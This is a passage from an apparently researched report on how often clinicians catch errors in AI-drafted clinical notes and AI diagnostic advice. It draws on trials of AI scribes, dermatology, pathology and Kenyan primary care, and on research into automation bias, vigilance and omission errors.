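| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| After the doctor signed | 328 | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

The doctors' review cut clinically significant errors by 49%, from 41 to 21. With so few errors, the 95% interval is roughly 34% to 64%, even if the errors were independent. The 49% is a net reduction, so if the doctors introduced any new errors, they caught more than half of the original ones.

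One of the missed errors was in an instruction for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller. The doctor had dictated a dose every four hours as needed for pain. The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back, so the signed note prescribed a dose every four hours whether or not the patient was in pain.

The transcriptionists removed 91% of the clinically significant errors, a much higher share than the doctors did. But they received the raw text, with its many obvious mistakes, while the doctors received text containing only the errors a trained reader had missed, so the difference doesn't show that the transcriptionists were better reviewers. The doctors might have removed far more than half of the errors in the raw text. Because a detection rate depends on both the reviewer and the kind of draft, a manufacturer can't assume that a rate measured for one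 product will apply to another.

The doctors also corrected small errors more thoroughly in some types of document than in others. They removed 59% of all errors from office notes, but only 16% from discharge summaries and 19% from operation reports. The reductions in clinically significant errors varied much less, from 45% to 54%. Perhaps doctors reviewing a long discharge summary corrected the errors that mattered and left the rest.

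The study also gives a rough idea of how many errors a diligent checker misses. Two annotators independently checked a subset of 33 notes, and each missed about 22% of the errors that the other found. Most of the missed errors were trivial changes to ordinary words, but the annotators had an accurate transcript to compare with and were not under pressure to see patients.

Reviewing a scribe's draft is probably harder than reviewing dictation, because the scribe selects the content and may leave out a symptom that the doctor never put into words.

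No published study appears to have made the same comparison for signed notes drafted by an AI scribe. Most evaluations assess only the draft. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, for example, Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) tested six products on simulated visits and found that none was consistently free of errors, but they rated the notes before any clinician had corrected them. In *AI Scribe Safety*, Sorin and Klang (August 2026) still called for studies that follow errors from the visit through the draft to the signed note and later documents that include text copied from it.

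Much of the material needed to measure how often clinicians catch errors already exists. Jeong and colleagues, who worked or interned at Abridge, had drafts and edited versions from tens of thousands of encounters, and used them to study how to train better models. In the Hawaii pilot, Abridge kept recordings and transcripts for 30 days before deleting them, so reviewers could have checked signed notes against the recordings during that time. They would also have needed to ask the clinicians about some of the differences, because a line with no support in the recording may be a fabrication or something the doctor knew and added.

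### Notes written without AI

Clinicians make many errors in notes they write themselves. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared recordings of 49 visits at US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics with the notes that 11 clinicians wrote. Of these notes, 31 accurately reflected the discussion of issues that patients raised, but only 21 did so for issues that clinicians raised. Most notes left something out, and the Regenstrief Institute (2024) reports that nearly half contained information that was not in the transcript. Some of that information may have been correct, because clinicians can observe something, such as a rash, without mentioning it.

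Direct comparisons of AI and human notes have had conflicting results. Reddy and colleagues gave recordings of five standardised visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, and the human notes scored higher on every aspect of quality (reported by UW Medicine, 2026). In a smaller trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (2026), the AI notes scored higher overall (37.1 out of 40 against 34.6). They were more thorough and better organised but slightly less accurate (4.67 out of 5 against 4.83), though the difference in accuracy is too small to mean much with 18 pairs of notes.

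The reliability of the scores is doubtful. Both studies used versions of the same rating scale, and Fox and colleagues cite an earlier test in which two raters' scores on that scale for 220 emergency department notes had almost no correlation (0.07). Both studies also rated the AI's notes unedited, so neither compares a reviewed draft with a note that a clinician wrote alone.

Even with mediocre review, a scribe might well produce better records than clinicians do on their own, and a hospital could reasonably buy it for that reason. But better records would not justify a high detection rate in the manufacturer's risk file. If anything, the omissions in clinicians' own notes are a reason to expect them to miss omissions in drafts, because a doctor who wouldn't have thought to write down a symptom is unlikely to notice that the draft left it out.

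## How often do clinicians resist wrong clinical advice?

A clinician reviewing a drafted note looks for mistakes in the text. When software suggests a diagnosis or treatment, the clinician has to weigh the suggestion against their own judgement, often with no original to check it against. Most trials of such decision support report how accurate clinicians are with the software's advice. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, describe recent meta-analyses in which clinicians assisted by language models did better on average than clinicians alone, although the benefit varied considerably.

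Such an improvement doesn't show that clinicians catch errors. Suppose doctors working alone get 750 of 1,000 cases right and the software gets 950 right. A doctor who copied the software every time would improve from 75% to 95% without catching any of its 50 errors. To find out whether clinicians catch errors, researchers have to look at the cases the software got wrong, and there are usually few of them.

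Two measures apply when the software gives wrong advice. The detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that still end in a correct decision. Resistance is how often clinicians who already had the right answer kept it after the software gave a wrong one. The detection rate can be low even when resistance is high, because it also includes cases in which the clinician did not have the right answer to begin with.

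### When the citations looked convincing

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured resistance directly in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built a system called CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and gives an answer with the passages it relied on. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for 736 decisions. For each question, the physician first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and kept or changed their original answer.

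CORA's advice was a clear success by the usual standard of such trials. Physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the advice, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Thirty-seven of the 46 physicians improved and only one got worse.

In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 31 of them (64.6%), but this resistance depended heavily on how they judged the sources. They kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they judged that none of the sources supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when they judged that at least one did.

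Judging a source supportive also helped physicians when CORA was right. Those who had started with a wrong answer switched to CORA's correct one 76.9% of the time if they found a source supportive, and 34.0% of the time if they did not. Believing the sources usually worked because CORA was usually right, but it failed when a passage dealt with the right disease or drug without settling the question.

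The two resistance figures are imprecise because their denominators are only 25 and 23. Their 95% confidence intervals run from 79% to 100% and from 17% to 53%, so the gap is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain. Its cause is also uncertain because Chanda and colleagues did not vary the sources experimentally. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely both to find a passage convincing and to switch. Showing sources is often proposed as a way to make review easier, but no group saw CORA's answers without them, so the study can't show whether sources made physicians easier to mislead than the answers alone would have. In an older experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), which Bokov and colleagues cite, visual explanations did not cancel the harm done by biased advice.

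In some ways the study made review easier than it would be in a clinic. Physicians had to commit to an answer before seeing CORA's, and they had to rate every source before continuing. Few products enforce a check that thorough. Even so, physicians gave up a correct answer in about a third of the cases where CORA contradicted it with a wrong one.

The study's counts also give a detection rate. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physician had been right in 48 of these and wrong in the other 44, none of which ended in a correct answer. Physicians ended with the correct answer in 31 of the 92, a detection rate of 34%, which is about the same as in Biro's simulation with patient messages. If no physician had given in to CORA, the rate would have been only 52%.

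### The pathology trial

The best evidence on the other side comes from lung pathology. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, report a trial in which eight pathologists read 658 cases twice, once alone and once with the predictions of an image model called PulmoFoundation. Four weeks separated the two readings, and chance decided which came first. (The software classifies slides rather than writing text, but the pathologist's position is that of any clinician who receives a suggested diagnosis.)

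Accuracy was 83.2% without the software and 91.7% with it, and all eight pathologists improved. Across 5,264 pairs of readings, the pathologist was wrong without the software and right with it in 477 (9.1%), and right without it but wrong with it in 32 (0.6%). In only 12 of those 32 had the pathologist adopted a wrong prediction. The software had displayed the right diagnosis in at least 19 of the other 20, so these look like ordinary inconsistency between readings of the same slide a month apart.

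Pathologists gained about 15 correct diagnoses for every one they lost. That is very good for patients, and a hospital could reasonably adopt the software because of it. But the 0.6% is weaker evidence that pathologists resist wrong advice, because they rarely received any. The software's prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings (2.3%). In those 120, the pathologist's final diagnosis was right 26 times, a detection rate of 22%, and matched the wrong prediction 93 times.

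In 81 of those 93 readings, the same pathologist had also been wrong when reading the case alone, so the software had not changed a right answer to a wrong one. The pathologists and the software tended to misread the same slides. Without the software, pathologists were wrong about 17% of the time. If their errors had been unrelated to the software's, they would have been wrong alone in about 20 of the 120 readings, but they were wrong in at least 81.

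The clinician and the software can both miss the same errors, and Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, think hospitals should measure this overlap before they adopt a product. They propose recording the clinician's unaided answer and the software's answer for each case and counting how often both are wrong. In their invented example, the clinician errs in 9.5% of cases and the software in 7.5%. If the errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, so an observed 1.5% would be about twice the expected overlap. By the same calculation, the overlap was at least four times the expected rate in the pathology trial and 1.6 times in the CORA study.

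The 120 wrong predictions behind the pathology figure came from only 15 different cases, because all eight pathologists read every case. A different 15 cases could have given a noticeably different overlap.

| | Chanda and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions made with the software's advice | 736 | 5,264 |
| Software wrong | 92 (12.5%) | 120 (2.3%) |
| Software wrong, clinician right when working alone | 48 | 39 at most |
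| Software wrong, final decision right | 31 | 26 |
| Detection rate | 34% | 22% |
| Software right, final decision wrong | 67 | More than 300 |

The last row of the table is a problem for anyone who relies on clinician review. In both studies, clinicians rejected correct advice and made a wrong decision more often than they rejected wrong advice and made a correct one. CORA alone would have been right in 87.5% of the decisions, compared with 82.6% for physicians using it. The pathology software alone would have been right in 97.7%, compared with 91.7% for clinicians using it.

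In these two studies, clinician review increased the number of errors compared with leaving the same software output unreviewed. A manufacturer that lists clinician review as a risk control has to make this comparison. The trials' main comparison, between clinicians who have the software and clinicians who don't, is the wrong one for a risk file. These figures don't justify removing the clinician, because exam questions and single slides leave out most of what a doctor knows about a patient, and a raw count ignores how serious each error is.

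### Planted errors and trained physicians

Because good software makes few mistakes, some researchers plant errors in its advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran this way in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Manufacturers and hospitals often propose such training as the answer to automation bias.

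Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, along with ordinary medical references. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three doctors who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

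Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the advice in the flawed group was sound. If the sound advice worked equally well in both groups, physicians got the leading diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases with planted errors, compared with about 90% when the advice was unaltered. Some of the correct diagnoses in the cases with planted errors may have come from physicians who never looked at the advice, since consulting it was optional. About 70% of the participants in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI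 Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial is good evidence that trained physicians remain vulnerable to wrong advice. It can't show whether the training helped, because everyone had received it. Measuring resistance would also require knowing how many of the physicians would have reached the right diagnosis by themselves, but the trial had no group working without AI for comparison.

### Wrong advice in working clinics

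Most randomised trials of diagnostic AI use written cases, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. One exception is *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a large trial with real patients in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without an assistant based on GPT-4o. The assistant read what the officer typed into the record and responded with a green, yellow or red signal and an explanation. The software therefore checked the officer's work, and the officer had to decide whether its objections were right.

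Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the assistant and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. An expert panel judged the assisted officers' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans better, and attributed none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths in the trial to the software.

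This is reassuring about the product as a whole, but it is weak evidence about whether officers resist wrong advice. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 42 of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Bad advice was so rare that officers could have followed all of it without visibly affecting the failure rate. The more common problem was that officers neglected good advice. They followed 195 of the alerts fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all, and the panel thought their choice unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of those cases must have involved advice that the panel considered safe.

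In an earlier study of the same clinics, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 consultations from 2024, when officers had to press a button to get the software's opinion. The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), most often for an inappropriate drug. Officers adopted 25 of these in full and 42 in part (58% combined), and did not act on the other 48. The reviewers found no patients harmed as a result.

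Agweyu and colleagues compare the 58% with 22% for beneficial advice and conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful recommendations. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. When the researchers re-examined the recommendations rated as major safety concerns, they found that many were matters of judgement. Most involved an omission, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the officer had already written down. If an officer keeps a mistaken prescription after the software approves it, the software did not introduce the error, but the patient still gets the wrong drug. As in the pathology trial, some of the apparent deference arises because the clinician and the software make the same mistake.

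A randomised trial of a chatbot used when patients move from primary to specialist care offers some evidence that physicians don't simply copy its output. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers who tried to tell from physicians' notes which physicians had received the chatbot's material did little better than chance. Diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. But a physician who agrees with a sound assessment would write much the same note without it, and the comparison doesn't isolate the cases where the chatbot was wrong.

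### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from differences in how often the software was wrong. In the CORA study, physicians gave up a right answer for a wrong recommendation in 17 of 736 decisions (2.3%). In the pathology trial, pathologists did so in 12 of 5,264 (0.2%). Resistance hardly differed, however. When the software was wrong, physicians who had the right answer abandoned it 35% of the time, and pathologists did so at least 31% of the time. The pathology trial had less harm mainly because its software erred less often, and partly because the pathologists were less often right to begin with when it erred.

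Current models would probably be wrong less often than GPT-4o or Llama 4 Scout (the model behind CORA's answers), so harm per decision would fall. But these results don't suggest that clinicians would resist the remaining errors more often.

The task also affects how often clinicians resist wrong advice. Some of the Kenyan software's mistakes were easy for a local clinician to dismiss. It read "FGC", an abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision, and it flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, which it isn't at Nairobi's altitude. A subtle misjudgement about which of two plausible diagnoses fits better is much harder to recognise. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that clinicians defer more when outputs are harder to verify independently.

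Expertise helps clinicians resist wrong advice, but not enough to rely on. The usual reference is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists read mammograms with suggested categories that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment was designed to mislead the readers. It gave them ten correct suggestions to win their trust, then 12 wrong ones in the next 40. The difference between novices and experts is therefore more likely to carry over to practice than the size of the drop, which may not.

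A suggested category is also simpler to review than a drafted radiology report. The category is a single claim to accept or reject, whereas a report contains many claims and may omit a finding that is visible on the scan. The mammography figures therefore don't show how often radiologists would catch errors in drafted reports, even though they can check the image in both cases.

In the pathology trial, the software appeared more useful to juniors, who gained 12.5 percentage points, than to seniors, who gained 4.4. If juniors are also less able to recognise its errors, as the mammography experiment suggests, a manufacturer that measured the detection rate with senior specialists would overstate the protection that review provides in the clinics that benefit most from the software.

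The remaining difference is whether clinicians make their own judgement before seeing the software's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 American physicians, six written cases and a customised GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85%. Those who first wrote down their own answers averaged 75%, rising to 82% after they consulted the AI. The difference between the two orders was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI alone scored 87%.

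On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that would most directly affect a patient, physicians who saw the AI's advice first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who judged the case first. The researchers suspect that the advice is more persuasive when a physician has not yet formed an opinion. This would raise the average score here, because the AI was usually right and the researchers planted no errors, but it would lower the score when the advice is bad. The result therefore doesn't show which order better protects patients from a wrong recommendation.

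Physicians who answered before consulting the AI were still sometimes misled by it. After they consulted it, their scores on those decisions improved in 52 of 146 cases and got worse in 12 (8%). Every participant had heard beforehand that the AI could make mistakes, and one caught it describing a temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C) as a fever, an error that was easy to check against the written case.

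Amoei and colleagues nevertheless recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the software's answer. They argue that a reviewer can catch the software's errors only by thinking independently, and that disagreement between two independent opinions is a useful warning. The CORA study partly supports this recommendation, because physicians who answered before seeing CORA's answer kept most of their right answers, but it had no comparison group that saw CORA's answer first.

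When physicians answer first, their answers can also influence the software's. In Everett's trial, physicians pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the system had instructions to analyse the case independently. In a random sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, and in 3% when it answered first. Some of that gap may reflect the physicians' different position in the sequence, but Everett and colleagues conclude that the physician's answers at times influenced the AI. A physician who starts with a wrong diagnosis may then see the software repeat it, and the agreement would look like confirmation.

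## Why do competent reviewers miss errors?

Most of the clinicians in these studies knew enough to recognise the errors they missed. Doctors do much better when finding errors is the whole task. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test by Gertz and colleagues in which senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors planted in a set of 200 radiology reports, and their junior colleagues caught 80.0%. The errors were omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, residents found about half of the errors and more experienced radiologists found 69% to 94%. A spelling mistake is easier to spot than a missed diagnosis, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the one third that Biro's physicians caught. But they suggest that lack of knowledge is only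 part of the problem.

Psychologists have proposed several other reasons, mostly from research on quite different work. Studies of generated clinical text directly support only some of them.

| Mechanism | Where the main evidence comes from | Does it apply to reviewing generated clinical text? |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Laboratory tasks modelled on radar watching | Inferred |
| Low-prevalence effect | Simulated baggage screening and real breast screening | Inferred |
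| Complacency and automation bias | ECG readings, prescribing alerts, diagnostic advice | Measured for advice, inferred for notes |
| Anchoring | Diagnostic decisions | Inferred for notes |
| Missed omissions | Small tests with drafted messages and summaries | Measured, but not in signed notes |
| Errors shared with the software | Written cases and medical images | Measured for diagnosis, inferred for notes |
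| Loss of skill | Theory and users' own accounts | Inferred |

### Long watches

In 1943 the British Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. He had people watch a pointer move in steps around a clock-like dial for about two hours and report the occasional double step. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people made mistakes.

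In Mackworth's experiments, people watching a pointer missed more of its double steps as time went on. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, was clear after the first half hour. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that Mackworth could reduce or remove it with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance. Urging people to pay special attention had no effect. If the same is true of clinicians, an on-screen reminder to review carefully won't do much to help them catch errors in the last note of the day.

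Researchers still disagree about what declines as people monitor for signals. Signal detection theory distinguishes between sensitivity (how well someone can tell a signal from everything else) and the criterion (how much evidence they require before reporting one). In experiments published in 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that people became more reluctant to report a signal, while Mackworth and Taylor found that people became less able to distinguish it. Klein and Feltmate add a third possibility, that observers stop paying attention some of the time. This seems the most likely danger in clinician review, because reviewers can't check a sentence they haven't taken in.

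The clock test is a poor model of clinician review in other ways. A double step lasts only a moment, while a draft stays on the screen until the clinician closes it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance tasks and reading scans. Clinicians who sign each note after the visit are also interrupted often, which helped Mackworth's observers. The clock test is a closer match for a doctor who saves thirty drafts for the evening, but applying its results to that doctor is still an inference.

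### Rare errors

People are also more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe and colleagues showed this low-prevalence effect with simulated baggage screening. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion (how much evidence they needed before reporting a target) became stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity (how well they could tell targets from non-targets) did not change reliably. The criterion shifted no less in professionals than in novices.

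A worked example shows how much damage a stricter criterion can do. In the standard model, with sensitivity *d′* and criterion *c*, and with Φ as the cumulative normal distribution:

share of errors caught = Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*)

share of correct drafts queried = Φ(−*d′*/2 − *c*)

Suppose a reviewer has a *d′* of 2. With a neutral criterion (*c* = 0), they catch 84% of errors and query 16% of correct drafts. If *c* rises to 0.7, they catch 62% of errors and query 4% of correct drafts.

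The stricter criterion is reasonable if all mistakes count equally. Among 1,000 drafts, 30 of which contain an error, it reduces the reviewer's total mistakes from about 159 to 55, because false alarms fall by much more than misses rise. It is a poor choice only because missing a wrong dose can do far more harm than rereading a correct one.

In most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues analysed, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of trials. That is close to the 5.3% of drafts in which the Davis physicians reported a potentially serious error, and well below the 22% that contained an error in Biro's simulation. The size of the effect is less certain, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

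The effect was also stronger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right, and in some experiments it disappeared without that feedback. A clinician who signs a note containing an error usually gets no such feedback, so the laboratory figures may overstate the effect in clinics.

Radiologists seem to miss more cancers at work when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 positive and 50 negative cases to an urban hospital's breast screening workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where cancer was common. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers in the normal workload than in that session. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites this study for miss rates as high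 as 30%. A working day differs from a research session in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

The low-prevalence effect does not appear in every study. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, rare lesions were no more likely to be missed than common ones, even by novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. All of this research involves searching images. Checking a note means comparing its meaning with a memory or a record, and the effect may be larger or smaller there.

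### Trusting software that is usually right

The low-prevalence effect can occur without automation, but complacency depends on what the reviewer thinks of the system. In a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, Parasuraman and Manzey distinguished complacency from automation bias, a tendency to rely on automated advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) summarises their argument that both result from how people divide their attention. People are most likely to skip the independent check when they have a lot to think about.

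Goddard and colleagues' 2012 systematic review found automation bias in clinical decision support as well. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has generally been reliable, they are doing several things at once, and their shift is nearly over. These conditions are similar to those of a busy doctor using a reliable AI scribe.

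Clinicians can miss software errors in ordinary care even when they have the original data to check. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians had the tracings but still accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

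The closest experiment on generated work used computer code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was either correct, failed a visible check, or contained a defect that the checks did not reveal. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, while remaining highly confident. Many did check the code, but with generic tests that could not have exposed the defect.

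In earlier interviews, one user of AI tools described looking closely at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Programmers have tests that can catch errors they overlook, but a clinical note with the wrong dose looks finished, and no test flags the error.

### Starting from a draft

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a first impression. Amoei and colleagues discuss it as a cause of diagnostic error, in which a clinician fixes on an early explanation and gives later evidence too little weight. A draft written by generative software can create that first impression.

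A doctor editing a draft note can check whether each sentence looks right without asking what happened in the visit, as they would have to when writing from scratch. If the draft describes a cough as the main problem, the doctor may correct the cough's duration without reconsidering whether the chest pain mattered more. This kind of anchoring could explain why several of the physicians in Biro's study edited a faulty message but left the error in. They may equally have lacked the knowledge to spot it, or not read that part closely.

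The trials of diagnostic advice provide some evidence of anchoring, but they don't isolate the effect of a draft. In a direct test, half the clinicians would write a note from scratch after a consultation, and the other half would start with a draft that was missing an important symptom. If those who started with the draft left out the symptom more often, the draft would be the likely cause.

### Fluent text and missing facts

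Before generative models, errors in automated documents were often obvious. Speech recognition could turn a drug name into nonsense, which readers would notice. A language model can produce a grammatical sentence in the usual clinical style whether or not its content is true. Okumura argues that fluent explanations make a model's advice seem more credible. It is plausible that they also worsen automation bias, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly.

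Omissions give the reader even less to notice. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all scribe errors. They then tested whether AI models, given the transcript, would score a faulty note lower than its correct version. Across eight model setups, the models did so 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing, where chance would give 50%. Fox and colleagues suggest that a model has nothing to examine when the relevant text is absent.

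The evidence is mixed on whether clinicians also miss omissions more often than false statements. The physicians in Biro's study caught between a quarter and a third of errors, whether the draft had left something out or stated something wrong. But the study included only four errors, and the omissions were of urgent advice that a physician could supply from medical knowledge. If a consultation note leaves out a penicillin allergy that the patient mentioned, the doctor checking it can't deduce the allergy from medical knowledge.

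Having the source open helps only partly. In a small study reported in *CARE* (2026), three clinicians read AI-generated summaries beside the original text and marked what was missing. Fox and colleagues report that the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions without assistance, and regard the figure as optimistic. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) points out that linking each claim to its source helps a reader check for fabrications but not omissions, because an omitted fact has no claim to link.

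Clinicians also disagree about which facts belong in a summary. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians independently judged 250 possible omissions from AI-written hospital summaries. At least one considered 141 clinically meaningful, but both considered only 71 meaningful. So some reviewers who appear to miss an omission may have decided that the missing fact didn't matter.

An omission can also be partial. In one of Fox and colleagues' examples, the note's conclusion still refers to a finding that is missing from the examination section. Even their best setup did little better than chance when the note still stated the missing fact in full elsewhere, and they found no published figure for how often people notice such a gap. A clinician skimming the note might well see the remaining mention and assume the rest is there.

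### Errors the reviewer cannot detect

Unlike in the cases above, a reviewer sometimes cannot catch the error even in principle. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, scripted five consultations between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient or caregiver, with 20 deliberate interpreter mistakes in total. Medical students acted them out, and the researchers played the recordings to two commercial scribes. One scribe carried 11 of the mistakes (55%) into its notes, and the other carried 12 (60%).

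| Interpreter's mistake | Scribe A | Scribe B |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Substitution | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Addition | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| In interpreting the patient's words | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| In interpreting the clinician's words | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

In one consultation, the patient's throat itched, the interpreter said it was burning, and both notes recorded burning. A clinician who speaks no Spanish would remember hearing "burning" and find that the note matched. More time or concentration would not help, because the clinician's memory contains the same mistake. Reviewers will catch almost no errors like this unless they have another reason to question the patient again.

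Interpreting mistakes that did not reach the notes could also be dangerous. A clinician told the patient to take two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, but the interpreter said every four. Both scribes wrote "six hours", as the clinician had said, so the clinician would rightly see no error in the note. The patient, however, went home believing that 12 tablets a day were allowed instead of eight.

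In another consultation, the clinician asked about black stools or bright-red blood, but the interpreter asked only about the blood. The patient said no, and both notes recorded that they had denied black stools as well. Rabotin and colleagues counted this as a mistake carried into the note. Without such borderline cases, the totals fall to 45% and 55%.

One scribe sometimes did better than the interpreter. For example, it recorded that a child wheezed, which the caregiver had said in Spanish but the interpreter had left out. A reviewing clinician who had never heard about the wheezing might delete it as a fabrication, making the note worse.

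The study was small and scripted, and it tested the August 2025 versions of the scribes. No clinicians reviewed the notes, so the claim that they would miss the mistakes is an inference from what they could have heard, though a fairly safe one. The scribe did not cause these mistakes, and a doctor writing the note by hand would probably have made many of them too. But a manufacturer that lists clinician review as a control for inaccurate notes should exclude interpreted visits from the claim, or add someone who understands both languages.

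### Do clinicians and software make the same mistakes?

The interpreter study is an extreme case of clinician and software sharing an error. Knight and Leveson found a milder form among programs in 1986, when they tested 27 independently written versions of the same program a million times each. The versions failed on the same inputs substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been unrelated. Eckhardt and Lee had explained the year before that this should be expected, because some inputs are harder than others and even very different designs tend to fail on them.

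Amoei and colleagues apply this to medicine. Doctors and language models often fail for different reasons. Doctors get tired, while a model may change its answer when given the same facts in a different order. But both can struggle with an unusual case, and a model trained on what doctors write may learn their habits of thought. In screening mammography, lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. The lung pathology trial showed a similar overlap.

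Some evidence also supports using clinicians as a check. Zöller and colleagues compared doctors and language models on 2,133 written cases and found that a doctor's errors differed more from a model's than two models' errors differed from each other. On that evidence, a doctor is likely to add more as a second reader than another language model would.

These results concern diagnosis. In a consultation note, the overlap probably depends on what caused the error. If a siren drowned out the patient's answer, neither the scribe nor the doctor may have heard it properly, but if the software invented a physical examination, the doctor knows that it never took place. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital or clinic that has published how much its own clinicians' errors overlap with those of a fixed version of a language model. Measuring this would take a large audit, because shared errors are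 rare. They calculate that even if the errors were unrelated, an audit of 1,000 cases would pass their suggested test only 3% of the time, and one of 20,000 cases 60%.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers may also get worse over the years if software does the work that once kept them in practice. Dissanayake and colleagues trace this worry to Bainbridge, who argued in "Ironies of Automation" that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the experience they need when the automation fails. Writing a note makes a doctor select and organize the facts of a case. A doctor who only edits notes gets less practice at this, and a trainee may never learn it properly.

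There is still little evidence that relying on AI erodes people's skill at reviewing generated text. One of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI wrote everything, but this is one person's impression, and it is about programming.

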